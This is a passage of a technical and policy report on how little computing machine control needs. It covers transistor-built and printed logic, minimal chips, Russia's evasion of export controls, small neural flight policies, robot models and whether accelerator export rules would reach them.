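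The board contains only the processor, and memory would take many more parts. A common design uses six transistors for each bit, so 512 bytes of working memory, as much as the washing-machine chip has, would need 24,576 transistors, more than seven times as many as the processor. The replica also contains some integrated circuits, because its makers could no longer buy one type of transistor separately and took 630 of them from small chips that hold four each. For a simple control loop, building an op-amp from separate transistors would make more sense, and the same group has also done that.

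### Logic from plastic and air

Even individual transistors are made in semiconductor factories. Cañada and Velásquez-García (2024), in *Semiconductor-free, monolithically 3D-printed logic gates and resettable fuses*, avoided semiconductors by printing switches from a biodegradable plastic containing copper particles, using standard 3D-printing equipment. A current heats a narrow strip of the material. The plastic expands and, by the researchers' best explanation, moves the copper particles apart, so the resistance rises sharply. When the strip cools, the particles come together and it conducts again.

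Where two strips cross, a voltage on one can control the resistance of the other, so the crossing acts as a switch, somewhat like a transistor. The researchers combined these switches into logic gates. Their university, MIT (2024), reports that the switches showed no deterioration after 4,000 cycles and could turn a motor on and off. But at one cycle every ten seconds, 4,000 cycles take only about 11 hours, so this isn't evidence that a printed switch would last a month in a factory.

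Switching also takes seconds, and the heating uses a lot of power, according to Hackaday's *MIT Demonstrates Fully 3D Printed Active Electronic Components* (2025). One reader, commenting on the article, calculated from the paper's figures that a switch takes more power to operate than it can pass on to the next one. If that is right, long chains of gates would need some other amplifier between them, which would be a much more serious obstacle to building a processor than low speed. Cañada and Velásquez-García themselves say that the devices can't compete with chips. In February 2026, RLE, MIT's electronics research laboratory, reported that the group had since printed an entire electric motor, which is progress on actuators but doesn't make the logic faster.

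Pneumatic logic has advanced further as a way to move robots. UC San Diego's *This Robot Doesn't Need Any Electronics* (2021) describes a soft four-legged robot from Michael Tolley's group that needs only a constant supply of pressurised air. The group's paper, *Electronics-free pneumatic circuits for controlling soft-legged robots*, reports a basic walking gait from just three valves. If each valve turns high pressure into low and low into high, three valves in a ring can never settle, because an odd number of reversals always produces the opposite of the starting value. The pressure keeps rising and falling at each valve in turn, which can drive the legs.

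A version with two such circuits and seven valves raised the robot's speed by 270%. Another circuit let it respond to a sensor and change direction by switching between gaits. The robot can select among these actions, but the designers had to build each one into the tubing.

Later robots are easier to make. *Walking on Air* (Advanced Science News, 2025) describes one that a desktop 3D printer produces in a single step and that runs on a gas cylinder. In a University of Oxford design (2025), air-powered limbs synchronize through their contact with the ground, so the robot's body does some of the coordination that would otherwise need a controller. This approach works well for rhythmic walking, but following a map would require memory and many more valves.

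### What people could still do this way

The number of operations in a control loop helps show whether running it without a processor is practical or only possible in theory. An analog circuit can multiply a voltage by a fixed number with a single resistor. Estimating 12 quantities from six readings with stored gains takes 216 multiplications, so a circuit with about 216 resistors and 12 integrators could in principle do it, although drift would make it hard to keep the estimates accurate.

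The transistor-built 6502 is far too slow for predictive control of a drone, which needs a new decision within about 10 milliseconds. Each decision requires about 40,000 multiplications, and if each multiplication took 500 clock cycles, one decision would take nearly seven minutes.

| Task | Prospects without a processor |
|---|---|
| Holding a temperature, pressure or liquid level | Practical with air or analog circuits |
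| Starting, stopping and short fixed sequences | Practical with relays or cams |
| Stabilising one type of vehicle | Proven with analog circuits, but takes expert design |
| Estimating 12 quantities with stored gains | Possible with analog circuits, but hard to keep accurate |
| Predictive control of a fast machine | Possible only in principle |
| Recognising objects in camera pictures | Possible only in principle |

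Even for the practical tasks, few people would now choose these methods if they could get a microcontroller. A microcontroller takes up less space, holds its settings for years and lets its owner correct a mistake by changing a line of code. A relay panel or an analog circuit has no software, so somebody has to change it by hand with a screwdriver or a soldering iron. For the same reason, nobody can change its behaviour over a network, whether to attack it or to impose a new rule.

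## Who can supply a sufficient controller

Most people who wanted to control a machine would choose a microcontroller, so whether almost anyone can obtain enough computing depends mainly on who can make or sell simple chips. The number of transistors in a chip is a good first guide to who can make it, because it largely determines how advanced the fab has to be.

### How small a useful chip can be

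A processor like the 6502 needs 3,218 transistors. Atmel's PID routine takes 534 bytes, or 4,272 bits, and a permanent memory can hold each bit in a single transistor. Working memory of 64 bytes, at six transistors per bit, takes another 3,072. The total is about 10,600 transistors, plus a timer and the circuits that read the sensor and set the output. This is a rough minimum, because Atmel wrote the routine for a different processor and a 6502 version would be longer.

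Real products have been about this size. Texas Instruments' TMS 1000, a 4-bit microcontroller from 1974 that ran toys and microwave ovens, had about 8,000 transistors by commonly quoted figures. Rubin has 42 million times as many. The ATmega328P, the chip that runs Grbl, is larger mainly because of its memory. Its 2 kilobytes of working memory need about 98,000 transistors, and its 32 kilobytes of program memory need about 262,000 storage cells. Together, these transistors and cells number about a millionth of Rubin's transistor count.

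Chips this simple don't need a recent manufacturing process. The TMS 1000 had features about 8,000 nanometres wide, and fabs make most of today's microcontrollers at 40 nanometres or above. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process. Fabs in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, China, Russia and Belarus can make simple processors. By common market estimates, the industry makes around 30 billion microcontrollers a year and sells them for less than a dollar each on average. Some 32-bit models cost about 10 cents in bulk.

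### Chips from a garage, a flexible-chip factory and a laboratory

If every ordinary fab refused to sell to someone, that person would have to make a chip another way. Sam Zeloof began trying to do this as a 17-year-old high-school student in New Jersey. He set up a workshop at home and learned partly from old books and patents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The High School Student Who's Building His Own Integrated Circuits*. His first chip, the Z1 of 2018, had six transistors. According to Zeloof's *Second IC :)*, his second, the Z2, has 100 transistors and 10-micrometre features.

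The Z2 can't run a program. Knight points out in *This college student made his own processor in a home garage* that it is only a 10-by-10 array of separate transistors, while Intel's first commercial processor, the 4004, used the same technology but had 2,300 transistors.

Faults are the main obstacle to a bigger home-made chip. Of the twelve Z2 chips Zeloof had made, one worked fully, according to Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021). If faults occur independently, that result implies that about 97.5% of transistors work. At the same rate, the chance that all 2,300 transistors of a 4004 would work is less than one in a trillion trillion. Twelve chips are a small sample, and practice would reduce faults, but faults would have to become far rarer before a home-made 4004 was likely to work. Zeloof also depended on the chip industry, since he bought silicon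 wafers that already had some of the layers he needed.

Small companies can make processors without silicon wafers. Pragmatic, a British firm, makes flexible chips from a metal oxide on thin plastic. *Bespoke Co-processor for Energy-Efficient Health Monitoring on RISC-V-based Flexible Wearables* (2025) reports that the process works at low temperatures and typically delivers finished circuits in about six weeks. The technology is limited to tens of thousands of transistors, clock rates in kilohertz and memories in kilobytes, according to *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025), but the minimum for PID control is lower still.

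The survey *Computing with Printed and Flexible Electronics* (2025) lists several flexible processors that researchers have built and tested. PlasticARM was the first 32-bit one. Flex-RV was the first to use RISC-V, a set of processor instructions that anyone may use without paying for a licence. It has 0.6-micrometre features and costs less than a dollar.

The third example is a laboratory chip, a 32-bit RISC-V processor that Fudan University and a partner laboratory in China reported in 2025 (Semiconductor Today, 2025). Its 5,900 transistors are made of molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor that forms sheets a few atoms thick. It runs at 1 kilohertz and adds numbers one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers takes 32 cycles. If a multiplication takes 5,000 cycles, the three multiplications in a PID correction take 15 seconds, which is fast enough for a furnace that needs a correction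 every 30 seconds. Flex-RV also works one bit at a time, but at 60 kilohertz it could make about four corrections a second.

The table adds some commonly published figures for the older chips and PlasticARM.

| Chip | Transistors | Clock | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z2 (2021) | 100 | None | Home workshop |
| Intel 4004 (1971) | 2,300 | 740 kHz | Commercial fab |
| Fudan's processor (2025) | 5,900 | 1 kHz | University laboratory |
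| TMS 1000 (1974) | about 8,000 | up to 400 kHz | Commercial fab |
| PlasticARM (2021) | about 39,000 | 29 kHz | Commercial fab for flexible chips |
| Rubin (2026) | 336 billion | over 1 GHz | Leading-edge fab |

A well-equipped laboratory or a specialised company can make a sufficient controller for a slow process, but no hobbyist has yet made one on a single chip. Hardly anyone has a reason to try while finished microcontrollers are cheap.

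### What a ban would have to cover

A ban on sufficient controllers would have to begin with new chips. Every country with a suitable chip factory would have to agree to it, because one that stayed out could supply everybody else. The ban would also have to cover phones, personal computers and programmable logic chips, all of which can do a microcontroller's work.

The second source is existing stock. Distributors sell standard microcontrollers from catalogues, often in single units, and brokers trade manufacturers' surplus chips. Chips keep for years in dry storage, so a ban would take a long time to have its full effect unless governments also seized these stocks.

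Chips already in use are a third source, and by far the largest. At 30 billion a year, the industry makes about 300 billion microcontrollers in a decade, or more than 35 for every person alive. Many are hard to reuse because manufacturers lock the program memory or don't publish how a custom chip works, so salvage suits somebody who needs one controller better than somebody who needs a thousand identical ones. But salvage makes parts hard to trace. After Ukrainian investigators found its connectors in a Russian missile, the German firm Harting said that people can remove such connectors from civilian equipment like computers and use them in weapons, according to The Insider's *В российских беспилотниках и ракетах, атакующих Украину, нашли новые европейские комплектующие* (2026).

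And a machine that already works has its controller inside it. Somebody who gains access to that machine needs no new chip at all.

### Russia's supply of ordinary chips

No government has tried to ban ordinary controllers everywhere, but the export controls on Russia are a fairly close test of such a ban. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, Taiwan and eight other jurisdictions restricted the electronics that Russia's weapons depend on. The Common High Priority List contains 50 types of these goods in six tiers. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) explains that integrated circuits make up the first tier because Russia makes few of its own and the world has a limited number of suppliers.

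The comparison has two weaknesses. Precision weapons need navigation and signal processing as well as simple control, so their electronics are harder to supply than a pump's. But Russia has a large budget, intelligence services and a friendly neighbour with a huge electronics industry, so its purchases are not evidence of what almost anyone can buy. A complete failure by Russia would still have been strong evidence against the premise.

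The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, took apart 27 Russian military systems for *Silicon Lifeline* and found at least 450 types of foreign-made electronic component, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022). Many were ordinary parts that are also used in household goods such as microwaves and weren't subject to export controls (RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022)). B4Ukraine's *To cut Russia's silicon lifeline* reports that Russian customs records reviewed by Reuters listed more than 15,000 shipments of Western components between the invasion of Ukraine and the end of May 2022.

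The inventories have grown since. Ukraine's military intelligence agency had catalogued 4,672 parts from 164 types of weapon in spring 2025 (Diena.lt's *Ukrainos žvalgyba*) and 5,816 from 202 systems by August 2026 (TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* (2026)). Prosecutors counted over 16,000 that autumn. These totals are a poor measure of how well the controls work, because they rise as investigators open more wreckage and include parts that Russia bought before the war.

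Manufacturing dates are better evidence. Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) describes a drone that Ukraine shot down in mid-August 2026. It contained a microcontroller with STMicroelectronics' markings and a date code from early February, so the chip went from factory to battlefield in about six months. Twelve of the drone's nearly 100 foreign parts had readable dates. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024, so none of the twelve came from pre-war stock.

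This evidence covers only one drone and comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which wants tighter controls. Markings can also be false. The Insider notes that Infineon told reporters a transistor from the same drone with Infineon's name on it was probably counterfeit. If it was counterfeit but worked, the drone's builders had still found an adequate part without obtaining a genuine one.

### Volumes, prices and routes

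Trade statistics are much less consistent on how far the controls reduced supply. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Kyiv School of Economics Institute, 2024) put Russia's imports of priority goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the pre-sanctions level. The later *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), also from the institute, reports that the value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period, even though the war had increased Russia's need for them.

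Part of the gap may come from the data, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022 and the later estimates rely on what its trading partners report. Risinger and colleagues warn that this method systematically undercounts evasion. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) compared 2021 with 2023 and concluded that other countries had fully replaced the lost volume for 73% of strategic products, and that the dollar value of the imports had risen. The studies can't all be right about the size of the fall, but none found that the supply had stopped.

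Russia pays more for strategic products. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that its import prices for them rose by 122%. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more than China's other customers did. Its premium over world market prices on all priority goods was below 50% for most of the war, partly because it also bought some goods cheaply elsewhere. China charged its smallest premiums on integrated circuits and communications parts.

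A premium of this size burdens a country that buys billions of dollars' worth of components. But it would raise the price of a one-dollar microcontroller to only four dollars, which would hardly deter someone who needed just one.

Ribakova (2025), in *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*, told a US congressional commission that the controls had also caused significant delays in Russia's payments and deliveries and forced it to accept poorer Chinese substitutes. China, including Hong Kong, was involved in 90% of Russia's priority imports by value in 2023. Chinese firms made just under half of these imports. Another 18% were Western goods made outside China and resold through it, and 16% came from Western companies' Chinese factories. An earlier Kyiv Independent investigation reported that dozens of distributors inside Russia resell the imported chips to arms manufacturers.

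Enforcement can close a particular supply route quickly. Risinger and colleagues report that Russia's monthly imports from India of one tier of goods, which includes discrete electronic components and navigation equipment, were between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 and reached $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned India's banks in July, and by September the figure had fallen to $7 million. Threats to banks and traders therefore work better than one would expect from a simple ban on sales, at least where the seller has more to lose in the West than to gain from Russia.

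Integrated circuits are also the best evidence that the controls hurt Russia. It apparently tried to stockpile them before the invasion, when monthly imports from the Netherlands jumped from about $20 million to $63 million. Hong Kong later became the main source, but its shipments hardly made up for the lost Dutch ones alone. In *Western Chips Power Russia's War*, Cytera, an engineer and former semiconductor executive, argues that tighter enforcement could raise the cost and cut the volume, but that some leakage is inevitable.

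### Which chips Russia could replace

Russia has had more success replacing simple parts than complex ones. NAKO's *What Is Oreshnik Made Of* (2026), by a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, examined the remains of a new ballistic missile. Earlier weapons had relied on imported electronics, but this one extensively used low- and medium-complexity chips from Russian and Belarusian companies. Mostly simple domestic chips were apparently enough for at least one demanding machine. In drones, many of the parts are now Chinese. One antenna module contained 15 chips, only two of them American, and Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* reports a similar change for processors and power transistors.

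Elsewhere, substitution went badly. In 2025 Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, told Reuters that wreckage contained more and more Russian and Belarusian electronics, but that the chips were still poor (Hunder). By 2026, he said, Russian missile makers that had tried domestic replacements for American chips had gone back to the originals (UA.News, *Russian missiles continue to be manufactured using American microchips*). *Our own analogues did not give results* (dev.ua) names the Kinzhal missile as one example. Ukraine's defence ministry described the same reversal in another missile's guidance system, where 80–90% of the components on some circuit boards were foreign (Euromaidan Press, *We have guidance at home*). NAKO found that 78% of the microelectronics in the Iskander missile's navigation unit were of American origin (B4Ukraine, *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics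 Are US-Origin*).

These claims come largely from one side in a war, but studies of Russian industry support them. bne IntelliNews' *Russian struggling with import substitution, study finds* summarises a study by Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, of 22 types of technological product up to March 2024. Integrated circuits were among the nine that Russia had failed to replace. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service says that Russia has since dropped a target of making 80% of its electronics at home. It also says that Russian experts estimate the share can't rise above 60% unless Russia makes its own chips at nodes of 28 nanometres or smaller (*Russia has officially admitted the failure of its electronic sovereignty initiative*).

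Gary Somerville, who co-wrote RUSI's study, anticipated much of this in 2022. He doubted that Russia could reproduce the most critical chips at the same level of sophistication and in sufficient numbers, and gave the processors in precision-guided munitions as an example (*Silicon Lifeline*, 2022). A missile has to navigate very accurately while it shakes and heats up, and a poor chip can make it miss. Vlasiuk has cautiously suggested that one type of missile has become much less accurate. A chip that switches a pump on and off doesn't have to meet those standards, so Russia's failures are little evidence about that kind of controller, though they do weaken the premise for machines that need precision.

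### One qualified part now, or any adequate part eventually

Rich companies with no sanctions against them have also run out of simple chips. When the pandemic began in 2020, carmakers cancelled orders, and chip factories sold the freed capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Demand for cars then recovered faster than expected, and a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan and a winter storm in Texas cut supply further. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers built 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 as a result. Microcontrollers were among the scarcest parts. By one widely quoted estimate, TSMC made about 70% of microcontrollers for cars, so even chips made with older processes can depend heavily on one firm. Small buyers had trouble too, as distributors sold out of popular models and brokers asked many times the usual price.

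The Nexperia dispute involved even simpler parts. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes diodes, transistors and basic logic chips that often cost a few cents. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions by its management. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages a large share of the company's European-made chips. Within weeks, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico and cut production elsewhere in North America. Most of these parts weren't controllers, but a controller needs transistors and diodes to connect it to the rest of the machine.

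These cases are strong evidence against the idea that cheap parts are always available. But a car factory has unusually strict needs. A carmaker qualifies each chip by testing it for heat, vibration and long life, and a substitute has to go through the same tests. The factory also needs every part on the same day. If a car contains 1,000 types of part and each has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all do is about 37%.

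Somebody who needs a controller for one machine can be much less particular about the chip. If ten models of microcontroller would do, and each has only a 50% chance of being in stock, the chance of finding none is about 0.1%. The chance would be higher in a general shortage, when similar chips tend to sell out together, but this buyer can also wait, pay a broker or take a chip from an old appliance. Using a different chip usually requires changes to the program and the circuit board. Tesla did this work on a large scale in 2021, when by its own account it developed 19 new variants of its controllers to get around the shortage and wrote the software for replacement chips in a matter of weeks.

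Many buyers fall between these extremes. An arms industry can accept parts that no carmaker would approve, but it needs large numbers of them on schedule. Ukrainian intelligence claimed in August 2026 that Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones that month. At that scale, a delay of a few weeks or a bad batch of chips has military consequences, even though neither would stop someone from building a single machine.

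Waiting doesn't help if no adequate part is on sale. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union wanted large milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, to shape ship propellers precisely. It bought the machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan and their numerical controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company. Western export rules prohibited the sale, so the paperwork described much simpler equipment. When the deal became public in 1987, American officials said it had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, although some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived.

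The scarce item was a complete, proven controller, with software that could coordinate nine axes accurately on a very large machine. The processors were probably less of an obstacle, because Soviet factories already made copies of Intel's 8080, an 8-bit chip from 1974, and the controllers of that period had far less computing power than a modern phone. A sufficient chip is therefore not the same as a sufficient controller, and the difference is greatest where the work must be precise.

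Russian machine-tool makers still import 80–95% of their numerical controls and sensors, according to the Odessa Journal. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that computer-controlled machine tools and their components are the only tier of the priority list whose imports have grown since 2022. Before the invasion, Russia bought nearly all of these goods from countries that now refuse to sell. It has since turned to Chinese suppliers and pays them about four times what their other customers pay.

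## Tasks that bring large computers back

A numerical controller follows a path that somebody has already worked out. A machine that has to find its own way, or handle objects nobody has measured for it, must do extra work, some of which takes far more computing than a control loop.

A drone that delivers parcels has to regulate its motion to stay level and on course. It also has to perceive its surroundings, for instance by picking out a doorstep and a washing line in a camera image, and plan which route to fly, where to land, and what to do if a dog is lying there. Before the first flight, somebody has to design the controller by tuning its gains or training a neural network, usually on a different computer. A rule on accelerators can affect the drone only through the tasks that need an accelerator.

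### Flying on 2,084 parameters

Engineers increasingly train neural networks to regulate motion instead of using PID control. Roboticists call the function that turns measurements into commands a policy. Some neural policies are so small that they don't need an accelerator, the hardware built largely to run neural networks.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a neural network with only 2,084 parameters to fly quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. At each step, the network receives 22 numbers describing the drone's position, orientation, speed and rate of turn, along with its last four motor commands. It combines them into 16 values, updates a memory of another 16, and outputs four new motor commands. Based on its layer sizes, each step takes about 1,950 multiplications, compared with 3 for PID control of one joint and about 40,000 for predictive control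 of a drone. At the training rate of 100 steps a second, this comes to fewer than 200,000 multiplications a second.

The memory lets one network fly very different craft. A heavily loaded drone accelerates less than a light one at the same motor command, and after a few steps the 16 remembered values reflect the difference. A simple linear formula could estimate a simulated craft's thrust-to-weight ratio from those values quite accurately.

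Without retraining, the policy flew ten real quadrotors that weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The heaviest carried 1.2 kilograms of water bottles and only hovered, but with half that load it could follow a path. One drone recovered after somebody hit it from below and tipped it more than 90 degrees. On a small commercial drone flying a fast figure of eight, the typical error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a network trained only for that model. Even on the weakest of the ten, the policy used less than 10% of the available computing power.

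Training took three steps:

1. The researchers generated 1,000 random but physically plausible quadrotors in simulation, weighing from 20 grams to 5 kilograms.
2. They trained a separate "teacher" network for each one by trial and error. This took 31 minutes per teacher on one processor core.
3. They trained the small network to copy the teachers' commands. It received no information about which quadrotor it was flying, so it had to infer that from the drone's movements.

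Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a 16-core consumer laptop, and the copying took another 1.9 hours. Neither training nor flight used an accelerator, so a rule covering accelerators would not have applied.

### Smaller networks, and what a guarantee covers

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) tested even smaller networks. Each has two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons and either balances a pole on a moving cart or flies a quadrotor. On a test board with a 128-megahertz chip, the networks filled 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of program memory and took 10 to 259 microseconds per calculation. At 100 updates a second, even the slowest left the processor free more than 97% of the time. The calculation time varied by less than 25 billionths of a second, which would hardly disturb the timing of a control loop.

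Finding such small networks took more computing than running them. The researchers used an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered copies of a network and shifts its parameters towards the copies that do better. The search ran on up to 1,000 cores of ordinary processors, without accelerators, and could take more than 10 hours for the quadrotor.

The researchers also tested each network on many random simulated flights. A network passed if they could be 99% confident that it would break a safety limit or miss its promised performance in no more than 1% of such flights. This guarantee depends on how accurate the simulator is. In one version, the network only corrected the commands of a conventional controller. That version passed in simulation at all five sizes but crashed the real quadrotor at both update rates, mainly because the conventional controller relied on an inaccurate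 model of the drone. A network working alone completed the course. A small policy therefore needs little computing to run, but its owner still needs a real machine to find out whether it works.

In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) added a neural network to PX4, a widely used autopilot program, to replace the whole chain of controllers between the target position and the motor speeds. The network's layer sizes imply 3,236 parameters, and one calculation took 93.4 microseconds on a 460-megahertz chip. Converting the inputs and outputs brought the total to 137.6 microseconds, about 9% of the time between updates. The researchers used the network to fly a 1.2-kilogram drone around a square, but used PX4's usual controllers for take-off and landing.

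All these networks flew on 32-bit chips, so they don't show that an 8-bit chip would be enough. RAPTOR's parameters take about 8 kilobytes, which would fit in the program memory of the old 8-bit autopilot boards. But if an 8-bit chip at 16 megahertz needed 250 clock cycles to multiply two decimal numbers and add the result to a total, it could run the network only about 33 times a second, a third of the rate used in training.

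A more important limitation is that the networks receive position and speed already calculated. In Hegre and colleagues' flights, a motion-capture system in the room tracked the drone, and an onboard NVIDIA Orin NX only relayed the readings. Several of RAPTOR's drones also got their velocity from motion capture, and Eschmann and colleagues suspect that delays in those readings made the drones bob up and down. Outdoors, a satellite receiver can supply the drone's position but can't locate a doorstep.

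### The cost of looking

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, compared with RAPTOR's 22 inputs, and no short formula can recognise a doorstep from them. Autonomous racing drones have carried an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a module with gigabytes of memory that can draw 15 watts, according to Cao and colleagues. Much of the module's work is finding the course's gates in camera pictures.

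Perception for a narrow task can take much less computing. By 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich had flown a 27-gram drone that steered by camera and stopped for obstacles, using a processor that drew 64 milliwatts. A machine needs more computing when it has to recognise whatever is in front of it and relate that to an instruction.

Vision-language-action models take camera pictures and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and return movements for a robot. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) works out how fast such models could run on various hardware. Its main example, π0, has 2.7 billion parameters, about 1.3 million times as many as RAPTOR. It divides three pictures and an instruction into 800 pieces, and most of the parameters have to process hundreds of them. At two operations per parameter for each piece, one answer takes about 4 trillion operations.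 An 8-bit microcontroller that does 8 million operations a second would need nearly six days for it, even if it had the necessary 5 gigabytes of memory. Each answer contains 50 successive movements, so the robot doesn't need a new answer for every movement.

The table gives the estimated number of answers per second for π0 and three larger hypothetical versions that Jiang and colleagues devised for comparison. Jetson Thor is NVIDIA's computer for robots, the RTX 4090 is a graphics card for games, and the B100 is an accelerator for data centres.

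| Parameters | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19.0 | 32.2 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | Too large | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion | Too large | Too large | 9.6 |

These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes perfectly efficient software. A carefully tuned program on an RTX 4090 reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. *rMuscle* (2026), which presents a way of speeding up robot models, reports measured speeds of 13.4 to 19.7 answers a second for three of them on Thor, close to the estimate for the smallest model.

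Robot models can fail even when they respond quickly. *X2Real* (2026) tested four of them on simulated tabletop tasks. The paper's own model succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under conditions like those in its training and in 34.3% when the conditions changed. Another model succeeded in less than 5% even under familiar conditions. Success was often close to zero on some tasks, including plugging in a charger and driving a screw. A PID controller is far more dependable at holding its target, but that job doesn't include finding a screw.

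A robot can do some tasks even when its model responds slowly. *vla.cpp* (2026) delayed a robot model's answers by up to two seconds, and the robot still succeeded in at least 9 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are a small sample, and a delay probably does little harm when the objects stay where they are. Using new pictures too rarely did more harm. In a separate simulated test, the robot succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it made 16 movements before using a new picture, but in only 19 of 50 when it made 50 movements.

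### A robot computer just under the export threshold

Jetson Thor is a useful test of the export rules because it is among the most powerful computers used inside robots. By commonly published figures, it performs up to 2,070 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, assuming that half the numbers in a network are zeros, which the chip can skip. The export rules count the rate without skipping, known as the dense rate, which is 1,035 trillion. Multiplying 1,035 by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,140, about 86% of the 4,800 threshold. The dense rate for 8-bit numbers, about 517 trillion, gives almost the same TPP.

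Thor's score is above the lower limit of 1,600, but NVIDIA sells it for robots, so the exemption for chips not meant for data centres should apply. On these figures, Thor falls outside the chip limits, even though it scores about 65 million times as high as the 8-bit microcontroller. Other export rules, such as those on military users, may still apply.

By the same method, the RTX 4090 scores about 5,285 and the B100 about 28,000. A graphics card in a box beside the robot can therefore be over the threshold when the computer inside the robot is not. But Thor is only narrowly under the threshold. A robot computer twice as fast would be well over it, and regulators would have to choose between licensing robot parts and raising the threshold.

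### Planning from a data centre

The computer that decides what a robot does can be outside the robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, divides a robot's software into three layers. A large general-purpose model chooses what to do, a set of skills such as grasping works out the movements, and a local controller keeps the body stable. The local controller runs roughly 50 to 1,000 times a second, so it needs to be on the machine, but the other two layers can run elsewhere.

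In a simple version, each exchange has three steps:

1. The robot sends its latest camera pictures to the data centre.
2. A model there returns a short series of target positions for the joints.
3. Microcontrollers on the robot move the joints to those targets, correcting the motors many times between one target and the next.

The PUMA 560 arm's computers already divided their work this way, but the computer that sends the targets can now be in another city.

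Jiang and colleagues estimate that a robot with a 4G connection to a distant data centre could get 3.7 answers a second from π0 running on a B100. With a wired connection to a fast data centre nearby, it could get 42.8. Even a server with an RTX 4090, connected over WiFi, would be faster than a Thor on board the robot. At 3.7 answers a second, the robot would receive only about 5 kilobytes of data a second, since each answer contains fifty movements for 14 joints, or 700 numbers, at two bytes each.

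Adding a language model slows planning. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a model that rewords the instructions for a robot model cut the rate to 3.6 plans a second on one workstation graphics card. The largest general models take far longer. According to the survey, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 18.6 seconds per call when it issued movements directly, and about 40 seconds when it produced targets for walking. A 30-second walk took 250 calls, or nearly three hours of computing, and the simulator had to pause during each call.

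Many tests pause the simulated world in this way, which makes slow models look better than they would be on a real street. On hard routes through a simulated city, eight models succeeded safely, by the benchmark's definition, in 19.8% of attempts with pauses and 0.7% without. The effect of pausing depends on the task. On 54 other tasks with changing surroundings, Astra solved 23 with pauses and 17 without.

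Results for handling objects are better but uneven. RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks. When Astra sent movements directly to the robot, it succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 policies published by then. Other teams have reported up to 85%, with different software around the model and, in some cases, instructions for each task or more time. One system's success rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers recounted its results under the benchmark's own limit on steps. On RobotWorld, a broader set of tasks, Astra scored 19% and failed all 11 tasks that involved locomotion. Most of these figures come from preprints, and the experiments were not repeated for the survey.

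One evaluation on a real robot found that tasks took about 100 times as long as they would take a person, mostly because of the wait for the model. The model was also the slow part in simulated tests. *MESA* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on a robot with two arms and found that the model took a median of 13 times the robot's own time. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a median of 6.4 minutes per task with the same model, and says that waiting for the models it tested took up about 80% of the time.

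A 40-second delay makes it impossible to catch a falling cup, but it matters little for a valve that somebody adjusts every ten minutes. Slow machines are therefore the easiest for a distant model to supervise, though a person or a simple stored programme can supervise most of them just as well.

### What accelerator controls can still reach

The table puts approximate figures on all four jobs. Each of them can be cheap, and only regulating motion is cheap nearly every time.

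| Job | Example | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating | PID control of six joints | 42,000 operations a second |
| Regulating | RAPTOR at 100 steps a second | 400,000 operations a second |
| Perceiving and choosing movements | π0 at 3.7 answers a second | 15 trillion operations a second |
| Planning | Following stored waypoints | Almost none |
| Planning | One decision by GPT-6 Astra | About 8 to 40 seconds in a data centre |
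| Designing | RAPTOR | About 36 hours on a laptop |
| Designing | OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters | 64 accelerators for two weeks |

The last row uses figures from OpenVLA's developers, who trained it on A100s, NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators from 2020. At their peak rate, 64 A100s could do about 2.4 × 10²² operations in two weeks, roughly 1/400 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. OpenVLA builds on an existing language model, but including that model's training would still leave the total well below the threshold. Controls on who can buy accelerators could hinder such a project, but a limit meant for the largest training runs would not cover it.

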